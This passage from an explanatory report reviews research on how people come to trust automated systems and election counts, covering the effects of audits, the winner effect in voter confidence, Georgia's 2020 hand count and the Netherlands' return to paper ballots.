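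People chose the model more often when they could adjust it, but how much they could adjust it hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't change it, 68 percent when they could adjust it by two percentiles, and 71 percent when they could adjust it by 10. In a third experiment, people who had been able to make adjustments were more likely to choose the model again after seeing how well they had done.

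An adjustment of two percentiles can't reduce an average error of 17.5 by much. It seems to make people more willing to accept the errors, which is useful if the model is better than they are, but it would presumably also make them trust a model that was worse.

In experiments that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, people who saw an automated aid make errors came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might err made them trust and rely on it more, whether or not that was warranted.

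An apology can also help if it comes at the right time. In 2015, Robinette and colleagues found that a robot's apology or promise to do better restored trust in a simulated emergency if it came when people had to decide whether to follow the robot again, but not if it came right after the mistake.

A run of good performance is the slowest way to restore trust. In a 2023 experiment by Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues, people's trust in an AI system fell after it gave a few wrong answers with high confidence, and then recovered very slowly. Trust in the diagnostic aid in the life-support experiment also came back gradually. All these repairs happened within short experiments, so they are weak evidence of what happens over a year or between one election and the next.

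### Why winners trust the count

Voters' confidence in an election depends heavily on who won. *Contingent Confidence* (Clinton, 2025) drew on surveys of about 54,000 voters between mid-October and mid-December 2024. When television networks projected that Donald Trump had won, the share of Republicans confident in the national vote count rose by 31 percentage points, more than doubling. Among Democrats it fell by 12 points. The change was immediate, before post-election audits could have produced any results. Voters' confidence in their own state's count changed in much the same way, although states count votes differently.

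Clinton attributes much of this to motivated reasoning. Supporters of a losing candidate may find it easier to doubt the count than to accept that most voters disagreed with them. The people with the strongest feelings about the two parties changed their minds the most, which fits this explanation.

What party leaders say probably affects confidence too. Democratic leaders vouched for the process in 2024, and Kamala Harris conceded promptly. About twice as many Democrats expressed confidence after that loss as Republicans did after theirs in 2020. Clinton's analysis couldn't separate the effect of losing from the effect of what leaders said about it.

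The winner effect could also arise without wishful thinking. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other side will cheat, which would guarantee it a win, and a 90 percent chance that their own candidate will win if there is no cheating. By the rules of probability, the voter should then put the chance of cheating at 53 percent if their candidate loses and at zero if their candidate wins. A voter who knows few people from the other party may sincerely expect their candidate to win, and would then find a loss suspicious. Better information about the state of the race might help such a voter more than information about scanners.

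### Confidence around the 2026 elections

Winning in 2024 raised Republicans' trust in the vote count, but the boost did not last. *Trust in American Elections Has Declined Since 2024* (Kousser, Prather and colleagues, 2026) found that 70 percent of eligible voters trusted the national count just before that election and 77 percent just after it. About a year later, 60 percent trusted that officials would count the 2026 votes accurately. Over the same period, trust went from 54 to 82 to 65 percent among Republicans and from 89 to 77 to 64 percent among Democrats.

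Part of the fall from 77 to 60 percent may come from asking about a future election instead of a past one. Between the two surveys about future elections, the fall was smaller, from 70 to 60 percent.

The winner effect raised Democrats' confidence in elections after the November 2026 midterms. The States United Democracy Center questioned the same 1,222 Americans just before and just after the vote (*Survey*, published December 2). The share who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 47 to 54 percent overall, and from 56 to 73 percent among Democrats. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34 to 39 percent.

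People were more confident about their own ballots. After the election, 80 percent believed that officials had counted their votes as intended, up from 74 percent before it.

The level of public confidence that a poll finds depends on the question. In October, ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026) reported a higher figure than the 47 percent that States United found later that month. *Broad Public Confidence in Elections in the U.S* (Van Green, 2026) reported that most voters expected well-run midterms. The phrase "free, fair and secure" covers counting, but also who can vote and how states draw districts. Changes between two rounds of the same survey are therefore more informative than differences between surveys.

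### Georgia after three counts

In Georgia, confidence fell on the losing side despite a full hand count. The Center for Election Innovation & Research surveyed the state's voters before the 2020 presidential election and again in January 2021, just before a runoff. By then, Joe Biden had won all three counts of the state's presidential votes.

| Confident that officials would count these votes correctly | Republicans, October | Republicans, January | Democrats, October | Democrats, January |
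|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own vote | 93% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| In-person votes, among people voting that way | 91% | 78% | 89% | 98% |
| Absentee votes, among people voting that way | 98% | 79% | 96% | 92% |

Confidence in the new ballot-marking devices also fell, but only among Republicans. In January, 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in the devices, compared with 95 percent of Democrats. In November, 97 percent of the people who had used the devices said it went well, so bad experiences can't explain this.

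Democrats and Republicans differed most over the statewide count in the November election, which 99 percent of Democrats but only 31 percent of Republicans trusted. Far more Republicans trusted that their own votes would count, perhaps because they had seen their own polling place but knew about voting in the rest of the state mainly from the news.

The hand count may still have helped. Trump and his allies were alleging fraud throughout this period, and confidence might have fallen further without the count. We can't observe what would have happened in Georgia without one.

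*Effects of unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud on confidence in elections* found, in an experiment after the 2018 midterms, that reading such claims lowered confidence in elections, mostly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably reverse the drop.

Neither party's confidence in Georgia's count matched the evidence. Republicans lost confidence while evidence accumulated that the scanners had counted the paper ballots correctly. Nearly all Democrats trusted the count, even though the original totals left out thousands of ballots.

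### Does hearing about an audit help?

Experiments can separate the effect of an audit from the politics around it. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans. Everyone in one experiment read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some also read that an audit had confirmed the result, and some of those learned how far the audit's count differed from the original.

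Telling people only that an audit had confirmed the winner did not change their confidence in the election. People who also read that the counts differed by 0.02 percent were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won. The gain was about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. Reading that the counts differed by 1 percent had almost the same effect. Neither figure significantly raised confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended. Only two of the nine comparisons were statistically significant, both narrowly, so chance could explain them.

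Jaffe and colleagues consider it rational that people didn't lose confidence in a count over small errors when the winner was correct. But a 1 percent discrepancy is 50 times as large as a 0.02 percent one and could decide a close race. People who respond the same way to both aren't using the audit to judge how reliable the machines are.

Many respondents also misjudged normal error rates. Most Republicans thought officials miscount more than 5 percent of ballots, and only 13 percent of Republicans put the figure below 1 percent. In Georgia's 2026 audit, fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons showed a mismatch.

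In another experiment, the same people compared pairs of counties with different kinds of audits. They had the most confidence in counties that posted the audit results publicly. The number of discrepancies the audit found (zero, 10 or 100) had no consistent effect on their confidence. Republicans and independents preferred outside contractors to election officials as auditors, but Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues trace this to partisan reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican lawmakers had hired outsiders.

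People also preferred audits that covered 10 percent of the votes to ones that covered 1 percent. A risk-limiting audit can therefore look weak even when it provides strong evidence, because it may check very few ballots. The 156 ballots that were enough in the earlier example made up only 0.03 percent of the votes.

Explaining how an audit works may raise confidence in an election. In 2024, The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings* tested one-page graphics on more than 6,000 people. All versions raised confidence in the county or town that had done the audit, and graphics showing the process step by step raised it more than those showing the results. Confidence rose most among independents. Confidence in elections elsewhere did not change.

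Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026), in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, found a similar pattern with a one-minute video about vote counting in Maricopa County, Arizona. The video raised confidence in that county's count by about 0.27 points on a scale from 1 to 4, equivalent to roughly one viewer in four moving up one point. The effect was similar for both parties. Confidence in other elections hardly changed, though one version of the video slightly raised trust in the national count.

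These two results aren't independent, because some of the same researchers worked on both. Boudreau and colleagues measured confidence right after people watched the video, so the gain may have faded by the next day.

Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, showed some Florida voters their own county's audit report and others a website where they could explore another county's audit and ballot images. They concluded that seeing an audit can raise confidence and that the interactive format is promising.

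### The Dutch return to paper

The Netherlands ended a dispute over voting computers by getting rid of them. In 2006, Dutch voters cast about nine in ten votes on Nedap machines, the make that Germany's constitutional court later considered. That October, a campaign group called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers showed on television that someone left alone with a machine for a few minutes could replace its memory chips and make it misreport votes. The group also got a machine to play chess and showed that radio signals from a machine could reveal how someone had voted.

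The government withdrew approval for another manufacturer's machines before the November election because of similar signals. A government commission criticized the system the following year, and in 2008 the government decided to return to paper. Dutch voters now fill in a circle with a red pencil, and poll workers count the ballots by hand.

No Dutch election had been shown to have produced the wrong result, but as in Germany, there was no paper to recount, so nobody could confirm that the results were right. An apology or a run of smooth elections would not have solved that problem. Paper solved it, though it may have made the counts less accurate.

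The change in the Netherlands ended the quarrel over the machines, and in that sense restored confidence. However, campaigners and computer experts had led the complaints, and it is less clear how much confidence ordinary voters had lost. The Dutch also had no defeated president telling supporters that someone had stolen the election, so removing Georgia's machines would not necessarily have persuaded people who had just rejected a hand count. Dutch worries about computers also continued. In 2017, fear of hacking led the interior minister to announce that officials would stop using software to add up local totals.

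### Reassurance and the demand for checks

Convincing people that voting machines are accurate could make them less interested in checking. A voter may see no point in reading the printout, and a legislature may see no point in paying for audits. The closest evidence is about turnout. Cao and Athey (2024), in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, found that an intervention that raised trust in election outcomes also lowered turnout, especially among moderate Republicans. They suggest people may have felt less urgency to vote.

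Boudreau and colleagues found no such drawback. Their video did not measurably change how likely people said they were to vote or their willingness to serve as poll workers. But Cao and Athey used records of actual voting, which are better evidence than stated intentions. Neither study measured whether reassured people became less likely to check a ballot or support an audit.

Explaining a check to reassure people might instead increase their support for it. Verified Voting's *Bridging the knowledge gap* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 800 likely voters, who broadly supported risk-limiting audits after learning about them, with notable gains among Republicans and independents. This is weak evidence, because Verified Voting campaigns for such audits and people readily agree with a favorable description. Still, the survey gives no sign that learning about audits makes people think they are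 unnecessary.

The experiments offer little support for the opposite worry, that publicity about checks makes people suspicious because every large audit finds some discrepancies. People who read about a small number of errors were no less confident than people who read about none, as long as the winner stayed the same. However, the experiments did not include politicians, who can present any discrepancy in a real audit as proof of fraud.

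The evidence favors publicizing checks, but only weakly. The measured benefits are small, mostly local and possibly short-lived, while a change in who wins can quickly shift confidence among a party's supporters by 30 points. Officials shouldn't judge an audit by whether it persuades the losing side, because few audits could. They can publish the ballot manifest, the random number and the results so that suspicious voters don't have to rely only on the officials' word.
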